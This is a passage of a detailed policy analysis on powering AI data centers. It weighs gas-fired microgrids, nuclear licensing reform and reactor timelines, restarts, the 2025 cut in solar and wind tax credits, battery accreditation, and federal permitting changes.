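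Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that state staff also noticed that new modeling had doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants. The developers replied with a new design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35 percent, including more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*. Carbon dioxide emissions depend mostly on how much gas the cells use, so a cut that large presumably means the permit would allow less gas use. Oracle also plans to buy renewable energy, but Willis notes that this energy may not directly power the site.

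New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, argues that FERC should count the data center's emissions when it reviews the pipeline, because neither can work without the other. Torrez compared FERC's approach to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its tailpipe, Bowling reports. The comparison describes the project fairly, but a 2025 Supreme Court ruling is a serious obstacle to his legal argument. The Court held that federal agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects made possible by the one under review. New Mexico can still limit the plant's pollution through the air permit.

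A wider objection is that on-site plants will raise gas prices for everyone else. The United States produces roughly 110 million dekatherms of gas a day, and Project Jupiter's pipeline would carry less than half a percent of that. But 100 GW of similar plants would use about 16 million dekatherms a day, or 15 percent of production.

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, attributes the limits on gas supply to pipelines and other infrastructure rather than a lack of gas. In October, FERC proposed easier approval for some pipelines (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*). More pipelines would help with local shortages, and producers would drill more if prices rose. But a 15 percent increase within a few years would probably raise prices, especially if gas exports also grew.

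A rise in gas prices would hardly affect AI companies. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, an extra dollar per dekatherm adds about 1.2 cents per kWh to the cost of power from a small gas plant. For the site with 100,000 GPUs, that is about $11 million a year, or half a percent of what the chips would earn in rent. Households that heat with gas would pay the same increase and get nothing from the data center's early start.

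## Whether new nuclear reactors can arrive in time

Nuclear plants don't need a gas pipeline, and PJM credits them with 96 percent of their maximum output. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, now takes about a year and a half to decide on an application to build one. But reactors still take years to build, and none of the three commercial plants that received construction permits in 2026 has a start date before 2031. Reopening closed reactors is faster and could add a little over 2 GW by 2029.

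### How long each stage takes

The newest large American reactors are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which produce about 1.1 GW each. Their owners expected to open them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. They opened in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost about $35 billion.

| Stage | What it involves | Time on record |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineering a standard reactor and getting it approved | Nearly 4 years for the first approval of Vogtle's AP1000 design, and almost 6 more for the version Vogtle used |
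| Licensing | NRC review of the site, safety and environmental effects | 46 months for Vogtle, from March 2008 to February 2012 |
| Fuel | Enriching uranium and making fuel | Little trouble at Vogtle, but a two-year delay for TerraPower in Wyoming |
| Supply chain | Ordering vessels, pumps and factory-built modules | Overlaps with construction; late and faulty modules held up Vogtle |
| Construction | First concrete for the reactor to fuel loading | 9 years and 7 months for Unit 3 |
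| Commissioning | Loading fuel, testing and raising power | About 9 months for Unit 3 and 8 for Unit 4 |

Unit 3 took 184 months from license application to commercial operation. An 18-month review would have shortened that by at most 28 months, or 15 percent, and probably by less, because the owners started preparing the site before they had the full license.

Regulation also affects construction. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that steel reinforcement at Vogtle Unit 3 didn't match the licensed design, and the builders couldn't pour the concrete until March 2013. Simpler oversight might therefore save some construction time. But most of Vogtle's delay had other causes. Westinghouse hadn't finished the detailed design when work began, suppliers delivered faulty modules, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017.

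A license also doesn't guarantee that a reactor gets built. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and only the two at Vogtle are running. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them half-built, and nobody started building the remaining ten. Cheap gas and flat electricity demand explain much of this. Demand is no longer flat, but construction costs still deter utilities.

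### What the reforms change

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors, a category that covers most new designs. It also set a 25-month limit on decisions about repeat designs at or next to existing nuclear sites.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. The order also called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

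The main new rule so far is Part 53, which Congress requested in 2019. The older rules assumed that ordinary water cools the reactor, so developers of sodium- or gas-cooled designs had to ask for exemptions. According to the NRC (2026), Part 53 sets safety standards that any type of reactor can meet and lets developers complete licensing in stages. It is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

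Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expects approvals under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half or more. An earlier NRC analysis put the combined saving for the agency and one applicant at $54 million to $68 million. That saving would help a start-up, but it is only about 0.2 percent of Vogtle's cost.

The developers of all three plants with 2026 permits applied before Part 53 took effect, so the NRC had already sped up its reviews under the old rules. Part 53 might make later reviews even faster, or it might mostly reduce paperwork.

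Other changes are less advanced. In October 2026 the NRC let applicants rely on safety tests overseen by the Energy Department or the military. gHale (2026) called this the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*. The order's deadline for finishing the whole revision was then less than a month away. The largest piece, a 553-page licensing rule, was still a proposal (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), as was a separate rule for very small reactors.

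### Planned and actual review times

The NRC measures review time from when it accepts an application as complete, usually about two months after the developer submits it. The reviews below are for construction permits. Each plant also needs an operating license, but the NRC can review that application during construction.

| Project | Planned review | Actual review | Expected operation |
|---|---|---|---|
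| Kairos Hermes, Tennessee | 21 months to the safety evaluation | 18 months to the evaluation, 24 to the permit | 2027 |
| Kairos Hermes 2, Tennessee | | 14 months to the permit | 2030 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 27 months to the safety evaluation | 18 months to the evaluation, 22 to the permit | 2031 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Clinch River | 18 months | 14 months | No date |
| X-energy and Dow, Texas | 18 months | About 18 months | Early 2030s |

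Reported time savings in TerraPower's permit review differ because the sources measure to different points. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* says the safety evaluation came about eight months early. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* says the permit itself came five months early. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* gives the review time as 18 months, but the company received the permit two years after applying.

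The executive order can't explain all of the improvement. The NRC approved Hermes 2 in November 2024, six months before Trump signed the order, and took ten months less than it had for the first Hermes. The two designs are very similar, so the staff had much less to review. Clinch River also had advantages, since TVA already held a permit for the site and the reactor is based on a larger one the NRC had certified.

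The Energy Department chose TerraPower and X-energy in 2020 to build demonstration plants within seven years. TerraPower first planned to open its 345 MW plant in 2028, then moved the date to 2030 because Russia was the only commercial source of its fuel. Enerdata's *US NRC approves construction permit for 345 MW Kemmerer Unit 1 NPP* still gave 2030 in March 2026. By September the date was 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026). The opening has slipped three years even though the permit came five months early.

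That September, the lead contractor, Bechtel, left after it and TerraPower couldn't agree on terms for the next phase. TerraPower had announced the start of construction only in April. It told World Nuclear News that it would rebid the contract and keep its schedule (*Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). By mid-October it had not named a replacement, and the town's plans to house 1,600 workers were uncertain (Meadows, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, 2026). Replacing the lead contractor in the first year of construction will likely delay the project somewhat, so 2031 looks optimistic.

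**X-energy.** Dow and X-energy received a construction permit on November 9, 2026, for four 80 MW reactors at a Dow chemical plant. Dow hasn't decided whether to build them. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The reactors would replace old equipment and supply the plant with steam and electricity, so they wouldn't directly power any data centers.

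**Clinch River** has no construction date either. TVA is still negotiating how to share the cost of its 300 MW reactor with partners, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

In May 2025, Kairos began pouring safety-related concrete for Hermes, a test reactor that will produce heat but no electricity. Hermes 2 would supply 50 MW to TVA's grid under a deal with Google.

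The TerraPower, Dow and Clinch River plants would produce 965 MW between them. The New Carlisle data center campus alone needs about 1,240 MW.

### What the pilot reactors supply

Another of the May 2025 orders gave the Energy Department a goal of bringing three advanced reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The department can authorize test reactors, so the companies in its pilot program didn't need NRC licenses.

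Four pilot reactors reached criticality by the July 4 target date, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy reactors did so in June, and the Aalo Atomics reactor did so early on July 4. In August, Oklo's Groves became the fifth pilot reactor to reach criticality (Patel, 2026).

A reactor can reach criticality without generating electricity. Antares, Valar and Aalo ran "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction is so weak that it produces almost no heat. Groves is a test reactor for making isotopes. Antares plans to generate electricity with a different model, which the Department of Energy was still reviewing in October, according to Patel (2026) in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*.

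The program shows that a small company can build a test reactor quickly. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to a chain reaction. But a zero-power test can't show whether a reactor will run reliably at full power for years or what its electricity will cost. Aalo and the data center developer Crusoe plan to pair a reactor with AI computing in 2027 (Patel 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). Aalo's design produces about 10 MW, so a 1 GW campus would need around a hundred reactors.

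### Restarts and output increases

Owners can reopen a closed plant much faster than they can build a new one, because the reactor, the cooling system and often the grid connection are already there. Three American projects are under way:

- Palisades in Michigan, about 800 MW, closed in 2022. Its owner, Holtec, got NRC approval to return it to operating status in July 2025. Holtec first aimed to restart it by the end of that year, then moved the date into 2026.
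- Crane, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 835 MW, closed in 2019. Constellation originally planned to reopen it in 2028 and in 2025 moved the date up to 2027.
- Duane Arnold in Iowa, 615 MW, closed in 2020. NextEra plans to reopen it in early 2029.

Crane is the only one of the three in PJM's territory. It would provide about 800 MW of accredited capacity, equal to 12 percent of the shortfall in PJM's July 2026 auction. That is more capacity than PJM bought from all new plants and expansions in that auction.

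Even a restart can run into equipment trouble. At Palisades, inspectors found cracks in the steam generator tubes, and Holtec had to repair them. Few other closed plants could be reopened, since owners have dismantled most of them.

Existing plants can also raise their output, which the industry calls an uprate. Small increases may need only better instruments, while larger ones need new turbines or generators, which crews usually install during refueling outages. The administration wants 5 GW of uprates by 2030, which would add more than twice as much capacity as the three restarts. That target looks hard to meet, because the largest uprate deal with a technology company so far is for 433 MW and runs past 2030.

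### Contracts with technology companies

Technology companies have signed nuclear deals for many gigawatts, but some of the largest are for plants that are already running. These contracts may keep a plant open, but they add little or no supply. The table lists the main deals by the delivery date the companies announced.

| Delivery date | Buyer and seller | Amount | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
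| Already supplying | Amazon and Talen, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 MW | Nothing new, from an existing plant |
| 2027 | Meta and Constellation, Illinois | 1,121 MW | An uprate of 30 MW |
| 2027 | Microsoft and Constellation, Crane | 835 MW | A restart |
| Early 2029 | Google and NextEra, Duane Arnold | Most of 615 MW | A restart |
| 2030 | Google, Kairos and TVA, Hermes 2 | 50 MW | A new reactor |
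| 2030 at the earliest | Meta and Oklo, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW by 2034 | New reactors |
| 2031 to 2034 | Meta and Vistra, Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 MW | Uprates, alongside a purchase from existing plants |
| 2032 at the earliest | Meta and TerraPower | 690 MW from the first two units | New reactors |
| 2030s | Amazon and X-energy, Washington State | 320 MW in the first phase | New reactors |

These deals would add less than 1.5 GW to the grid by the end of 2029, nearly all of it from restarts. The restart dates are only targets, and the dates for new reactors are even less certain because none of the sellers has yet run a commercial plant of its design. In 2022, the NRC denied Oklo's first license application because the application lacked safety information.

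### Whether licensing or construction sets the date

If a developer submits a complete application in December 2026, the plant would open in mid-2033, assuming an 18-month review and the five years that TerraPower plans for construction. Under the NRC's earlier standard schedule, which allowed 36 months for a construction permit, it would open at the end of 2034. Reform cuts 18 months from an eight-year project, but the plant would open after 2030 under either schedule.

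Reform therefore matters mostly for the 2030s. A developer planning ten copies of a reactor benefits from reform on each one, and later copies may need much less review, as Hermes 2 did. A predictable decision date also makes it easier to order parts and raise money before the permit arrives. If demand from AI keeps growing after 2030, being able to add reactors quickly could be very valuable.

The administration also wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and plans $17.5 billion in loans for them, according to *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026). At Vogtle's cost, the loans would pay for about one reactor. They can attract other investors, but buyers would still have to pay most of the cost. Plants started in 2030 would open in the mid-2030s at the earliest.

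Skeptics of licensing reform point to a shortage of fuel. The TerraPower, X-energy, Kairos and Oklo designs use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, known as HALEU, while ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. In 2025 the only American plant licensed to make HALEU could produce about 900 kilograms a year. The Energy Department had projected a need for more than 40 metric tons by the end of the decade, which that plant would take about 44 years to produce at that rate. The department awarded $2.7 billion in January 2026 to expand enrichment, but new enrichment plants also take years to build.

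Fuel doesn't limit every design. The AP1000, the Clinch River reactor and the restarted plants all use ordinary fuel, so money and construction matter more for them. Clinch River has had a permit since September but still has no agreement on who will pay, so an even faster review would not have brought it closer to opening.

Grid rules can also cancel out the time saved by faster licensing. Oklo says that missing a PJM study cycle will delay it by at least 18 months, which is as long as the NRC's limit for a license decision.

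Construction and financing are probably the main limits on new reactors this decade, followed closely by fuel for the designs that need HALEU. Licensing mattered more when reviews took four years. Reviews now take 14 to 22 months, and shortening them further would save less than a year. By comparison, Vogtle opened about seven years late.

### Concerns about the NRC's independence

Critics worry that the NRC is approving reactors faster because the White House wants it to. Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a public reason. The 2025 order also tells the agency not to revisit risks that the Energy Department or the military has already addressed, as the NRC's October 2026 rule acknowledges. NPR reported in January 2026 that the Energy Department had rewritten its safety requirements for the pilot reactors without publishing the changes. If those requirements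 are too weak, the new rule could lead the NRC to license commercial reactors with the same safety gaps.

In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent committee of safety experts, which will now concentrate on new kinds of reactors and other important safety issues. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the change puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's own chairman supports it. The NRC says it will still independently evaluate the safety of commercial designs that the Energy Department has tested. Applicants must explain how any changes from the tested design meet NRC requirements.

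The agency missed its own accelerated target for TerraPower by three months, which is some evidence that its staff weren't simply approving applications to meet deadlines. But outsiders can't judge the quality of a review from its length, and the main test will come when these plants apply to operate.

A dispute over containment could delay TerraPower's reactor, which relies on several barriers to hold in radioactive material instead of a conventional containment building. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in December 2025 that the NRC had put off its final decision on the design until the operating license, when adding a containment building would be impractical. The NRC concluded that the design was sound enough for construction to begin. If it reverses that conclusion once the plant is half-built, the redesign could easily take longer than the five months that the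 faster review saved.

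## What the 2025 cut in clean-energy tax credits does to supply

Solar, wind and batteries make up most of the capacity that developers now add to the American grid. In July 2025, Congress cut short the tax credits for solar and wind but not for batteries. The cut will probably have little effect on data centers' power supply before 2030, because developers started more than 200 GW of solar projects in time to keep their credits. It could matter more in the early 2030s, when those projects run out.

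### How the credits worked and what changed

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created two "technology-neutral" credits for power plants that emit no greenhouse gases. Developers could choose either one but had to meet wage and apprenticeship rules to get the full amount. The production credit pays about 3 cents for each kWh a plant generates in its first ten years. The investment credit covers 30 percent of the construction cost. Batteries don't generate electricity, so they qualify only for the investment credit. Both credits would have begun phasing out in 2032 or later, according to Foley & Lardner's *ITC and PTC Changes Under the Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

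The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, limits the credits to wind and solar projects that began construction by July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027 (EY, 2025). A solar farm takes about two years to build, so a developer who starts one now will probably miss both deadlines.

The faster timetable applies only to wind and solar, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Is Very Ugly*. Nuclear, geothermal, hydropower and batteries can still get the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033. Ordinary gas plants never qualified, but Congress gave fuel cells a 30 percent credit even if they run on gas, which helps projects like Oracle's in New Mexico.

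### What counts as starting construction

Since 2013, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had let developers prove they had started a project by either beginning significant physical work or spending at least 5 percent of the project's cost, according to Weaver's *Court Decision Reopens Five Percent Safe Harbor Pathway*. The spending test helped developers who could buy equipment but couldn't yet dig.

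Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to enforce the cutoff strictly. In August 2025, the IRS dropped the spending test for wind and for solar projects above 1.5 MW, according to Steptoe's *District Court Vacates IRS Notice Restricting Clean Energy Tax Credit Eligibility*. A federal judge threw out that change on June 6, 2026, four weeks before the deadline. Holland & Knight's *Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026) says that the ruling covers all taxpayers, but that a successful appeal or new IRS guidance could still affect projects that relied on it.

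The ruling probably came too late to change the national total much. By the end of 2025, developers had secured most of the projects that will keep their credits, according to the *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* by the Solar Energy Industries Association and the research firm Wood Mackenzie.

Developers who started projects in 2025 also avoided new limits on components from companies with ties to China and a few other countries. A solar or wind project that starts in 2026 must get at least 40 percent of the value of its manufactured components from companies without those ties, and one that starts in 2027 must get 45 percent. For batteries, the minimum is 55 percent in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027. The Treasury still hasn't fully defined which companies count as Chinese-controlled, so a developer can't always tell whether a battery qualifies. Because China makes most of the world's batteries,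 these limits may hurt battery projects more than the rest of the law does.

### The cost of one solar farm

A solar farm with panels that track the sun costs about $1.06 per watt to build, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), or $106 million for 100 MW of panels. Suppose the farm is in a sunny place and produces 200,000 MWh a year, costs $1.5 million a year to run, and has to earn investors 7 percent a year over 30 years. Repaying the construction cost at that rate takes 8.06 percent of it each year:

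$106 million × 0.0806 ÷ 200,000 MWh ≈ $42.70 per MWh

Operating costs add $7.50.

| | Cost per MWh | Increase if the developer loses the credit |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | $50.20 | |
| 30 percent investment credit | $37.40 | 34 percent |
| Production credit | $33.20 | 51 percent |

The production credit is worth about $17 per MWh when spread over a solar farm's 30-year life, so a developer in a sunny place would do better with it. A farm with less sun or higher construction costs would gain more from the investment credit.

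These results are close to a forecast by LevelTen Energy, which connects buyers and sellers of renewable power. Groom (2026) reports in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* that LevelTen expects the loss of the credits to raise contract prices for wind and solar by 40 to 50 percent, and that preliminary data from Texas show prices up 120 percent in some deals. LevelTen benefits if buyers hurry to sign contracts.

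AI companies can easily afford the added cost, which would be about $150 million a year for a campus drawing a constant 1 GW. It matters more to households and other businesses, whose demand also affects how many plants get built.

### What developers are building

Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The EIA gives later figures in *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) and *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar* totals the plants on the EIA's list that opened from January to June.

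| Source (GW) | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026, as of February | Added in January to June 2026 | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27.2 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 40 |
| Batteries | 15 | 24 | 8.3 | 26 |
| Wind | Under 6 | 11.8 | 5.5, onshore only | 10 |
| Gas | About 5, including all other sources | 6.3 | 2.7 | Under 10, by SemiAnalysis's forecast |

The solar and wind figures for 2027 are EIA forecasts, while the battery figure comes from operators' reported plans. Developers usually finish less than they plan. In August 2025, they still expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA (2025), but they fell 11 GW short. The agency's November 2026 outlook implies about 31 GW of new solar for 2026, far below the 43.4 GW developers planned in February.

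Developers rushed to beat the deadline, mostly by starting projects. Installations of large solar projects fell by nearly 40 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* attributes this drop partly to the new deadlines, which gave developers less reason to finish projects by December and more reason to start others.

Total solar installations then rose to 11.4 GW in the second quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from a year earlier. SEIA describes this as a race to finish projects while they still qualify for the credits. That can explain only part of the increase, because many of those projects had years left to qualify and spring is usually busier than winter.

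Supply has not dropped so far. SEIA estimates that 216 to 240 GW of large solar projects will keep their credits, nearly enough to double the country's solar capacity. Developers generally have about four years to finish a project after starting it, which gives them until the end of 2029 for projects begun in 2025 and the end of 2030 for those begun in 2026.

Developers may not finish all the projects with credits. SEIA expects 217 GW of large solar farms to open from 2026 through 2031, an average of 36 GW a year. At that pace, developers would install about 180 GW by the end of 2030, so at least 35 GW of the projects with credits would miss their deadlines or never get built.

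### Forecasts beyond the deadline

In 2025, SEIA and Wood Mackenzie cut their forecast for large solar farms through 2030 by 55 GW, and the cut still stood at the end of the year, according to PV Tech's *US adds 11.7GW solar PV in Q3 despite permitting and political roadblocks*. The forecast assumes that federal permits will remain slow and uncertain, so the 55 GW doesn't reflect the tax law alone. In their September 2026 report, they raised the outlook through 2031 by 7.5 GW after looking more closely at which projects had secured credits. They still expect total solar additions to stay flat at about 44 GW a year.

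The think tank Energy Innovation, which supports clean energy, also expects the backlog to sustain construction through 2030. It forecasts a decline in new large solar farms in the early 2030s, Groom reports. SEIA considers the period after 2030 uncertain, because many developers say projects are hard to finance without the investment credit.

Higher electricity prices could replace some of the lost subsidy. If the solar farm in the example sold its power for $17 more per MWh, it would earn as much as with the production credit. The head of King Energy, a commercial solar company, told Groom that rising prices should make projects as profitable in three years as they are now.

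Electricity prices also depend on how fast power plants of all kinds get built. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the Texas market with data center demand growing by 6 GW a year and other demand by 3 percent. With no new supply, wholesale prices would double in ten years, from $30 to $60 per MWh. This is an extreme case, since the tax law doesn't stop construction, but it shows why losing a large source of new supply would affect every customer.

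### How much solar and batteries help at the peak

At PJM's latest rating, losing 1 GW of solar removes only 70 MW of accredited capacity that could serve data centers. The rating falls as developers add more solar.

Suppose a region's demand reaches 100 GW at 5 p.m. and is still 90 GW at 8 p.m., after dark. The grid operator adds solar farms 10 GW at a time, and each group produces 8 GW at 5 p.m.

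| Solar on the grid | Other plants must supply at 5 p.m. | Other plants must supply at 8 p.m. | Reduction in the peak from the last 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 GW | 90 GW | |
| 10 GW | 92 GW | 90 GW | 8 GW |
| 20 GW | 84 GW | 90 GW | 2 GW |
| 30 GW | 76 GW | 90 GW | 0 GW |

The third group of solar farms still saves fuel every afternoon, but the region needs just as many other plants as before. Similarly, solar in Texas has pushed the hours when demand is hardest to meet toward sunset. According to SemiAnalysis, planners in some congested parts of the state now give new solar no credit when they calculate how much firm capacity an area needs.

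Batteries can move solar power into the evening, but their accredited value also falls as developers add more. A 1 GW battery that lasts four hours can supply full power throughout a four-hour shortage, but only 0.5 GW throughout an eight-hour one. Once a region has enough four-hour batteries, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages. Batteries that last eight hours or more would help, but their accredited value would also fall as they became common.

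Applying these ratings greatly reduces the estimated loss of supply from the cut in tax credits. SEIA measures solar by the output of the panels, which is typically about 1.3 times what a solar farm can send to the grid. The 55 GW cut in the solar forecast is therefore about 42 GW at the grid connection, or roughly 3 GW of accredited capacity at PJM's rating. Solar may get a higher rating in regions where demand peaks on summer afternoons.

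The lost energy would matter more. At the output assumed for the example farm, 55 GW of panels would produce about 110 billion kWh a year, or 2.5 percent of American generation in 2025. Without them, gas and coal plants would have to burn more fuel. The loss might also affect data centers that accept power cuts when the grid is strained, since they need energy during the rest of the year more than they need accredited capacity.

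Losing new wind projects may reduce supply at peak demand more than losing new solar. At PJM's ratings, the 10 GW of wind expected in 2027 would add 3.7 GW of accredited capacity, compared with 2.8 GW from 40 GW of solar. But wind developers have less under way. Texas, the leading wind state, opened no new wind farms in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of the onshore wind capacity that opened in that period came from New Mexico's SunZia project, which took about a decade to develop.

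### Federal permits and the courts

Since July 2025, the Interior Department has required senior officials to review wind and solar decisions that lower-level staff used to make. The policy can delay projects on federal land and projects on private land that need a federal wildlife review or a right-of-way for a power line. SEIA, which lobbies for solar and storage developers, estimates that permitting problems affect about 30 percent of solar projects in early development. TaiyangNews' *SEIA* reports that the association also counts 457 solar and storage projects, totaling 100 GW, as at risk, though they may still get built.

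Courts have mostly ruled against the administration:

- In April 2026, a judge temporarily blocked federal actions that were delaying wind and solar projects. In June, a judge refused to end a suit by renewable energy developers and found that they were likely to win, according to Farah (2026), in *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*. The solar industry is still waiting for a ruling on the appeal over Interior's review policy.
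- Another court had ruled against the administration's pause on new wind approvals. Interior dropped its appeal in June, Farah and Clark (2026), in *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*, reported.
- In August, a federal judge in Oregon ordered the Pentagon to complete its stalled reviews of onshore wind farms, according to Tamborrino (2026), in *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*. The Pentagon checks whether turbines would interfere with radar or military flights. SEIA says the order doesn't clearly cover solar.

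These rulings should help, but a court that orders an agency to finish a review usually can't order it to approve the project. Developers also can't easily recover the lost time, because delays don't extend the four years they have to finish a project and keep its tax credits.

### The argument over the cut

Trump has argued that wind and solar are too expensive, get unfair subsidies and depend on the weather. A White House spokeswoman told Groom that the administration's priority is "expanding baseload power", meaning plants that can run around the clock. PJM's low ratings for solar support the point about reliability, but they don't justify treating wind the same way, since PJM gives wind more than five times as much credit per gigawatt.

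The industry replies that the country needs power soon and that developers can build solar and batteries quickly. Solar and batteries made up 70 percent of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to SEIA. Eric Gimon of Energy Innovation told Inside Climate News that small and medium-size solar farms are easier to build and can go in many more places. By contrast, SemiAnalysis expects gas additions to pick up only in 2028.

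Supporters of renewable energy also cite a 2025 analysis by the investment firm Lazard, which found that large solar farms and onshore wind are the cheapest sources of power even without subsidies. But Lazard measured the cost of energy over a plant's life, not the cost of meeting demand on a winter evening. If solar is already the cheapest source, developers should need the credits less than SEIA suggests.

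The industry's argument about speed is stronger, especially for batteries. If grid operators credited batteries with only half their maximum output, the 26 GW planned for 2027 would add 13 GW of accredited capacity. The gas plants expected that year would add less than 7.5 GW, even if all of them earned PJM's 75 percent rating for combined-cycle plants. The tax law kept the battery credit, so the unfinished rules on Chinese components could hurt supply more in the next few years than the end of the solar credit.

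## How far federal fast-tracking has shortened the wait

While Congress cut tax credits for solar and wind, the White House tried other ways to get power to data centers sooner. Since January 2025 it has loosened environmental reviews, offered federal land, ordered old power plants to stay open and pushed PJM to buy emergency capacity. The orders to keep old plants open worked fastest and covered about 4 GW. None of the large campuses planned at Energy Department sites is due to get power before 2028, and PJM's emergency purchase hasn't started.

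### When a data center needs a federal environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. For types of action that normally do little harm, an agency can use a categorical exclusion, which takes little paperwork. If it isn't sure, it does a short environmental assessment. If the effects could be significant, it writes a full environmental impact statement. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend.

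A data center on private land needs a NEPA review only if a federal agency has to approve or pay for part of it. The most likely trigger is a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands or streams. Developers can often avoid a separate review by building around the wetlands, or by filling no more than half an acre under a nationwide permit, which the Corps has already reviewed for a class of projects. In 2026 the Corps added data centers to its examples of projects that can use a nationwide permit. Air permits don't trigger NEPA, because Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act. A developer can therefore install hundreds of megawatts of gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, without a NEPA review of the turbines.

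NEPA usually doesn't apply to the slow steps for the hypothetical 1 GW campus in PJM's territory, such as zoning and grid upgrades, so faster NEPA reviews wouldn't directly shorten its wait. They could help if the campus needed a new interstate pipeline, a reactor or a power line across federal land. Such lines are more common in the West, where the federal government owns much more of the land.

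In May 2025, the Supreme Court made these reviews easier to defend with its ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A lower court had thrown out the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah because the agency hadn't fully studied the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed that decision 8–0. They told courts to defer to agencies on how much to study, and said a flaw in a review doesn't automatically cancel the approval. The ruling should mostly save time in court. Agencies still have to write the reviews, but they now have a reason to make them shorter.

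Agencies also loosened their own procedures. The White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations, and in June 2025 several departments replaced theirs with less strict ones. The Interior Department had already announced emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 for a full environmental impact statement. It used them to review a Utah uranium mine in 11 days. That is much faster than usual, but the mine won't help power data centers soon, and the emergency procedures left out wind and solar.

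### What Congress passed

In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have narrowed NEPA reviews and cut the deadline for challenging them in court from six years to 150 days. Senators negotiated their own bill instead. Its four sponsors were the senior Republicans and Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (Daly, 2026, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill*). The Senate passed the bill in November 2026 as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

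Congress sent the permitting bill to Trump on December 1, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). The White House celebrated the vote in that release, so Trump almost certainly intends to sign the bill. The Associated Press' *Energy developers, lawmakers find common ground on permitting changes* (2026) describes it as a sweeping overhaul meant to make big energy projects easier to build.

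The law may eventually do more for the power supply than any of the executive orders, because it covers the transmission lines and pipelines that NEPA does slow down. The think tank IFP had recommended on-site generation for AI data centers largely because permitting new transmission took ten years. But if a new line would take ten years under the old rules and the law removes two and a half years of review, a developer who started today would still not finish until the middle of 2034. Projects that lack only a federal permit will gain the most before 2030.

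### Executive orders and federal land

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for AI data centers and lease them to companies that would supply their own clean power. The data centers were supposed to be running by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any had been built.

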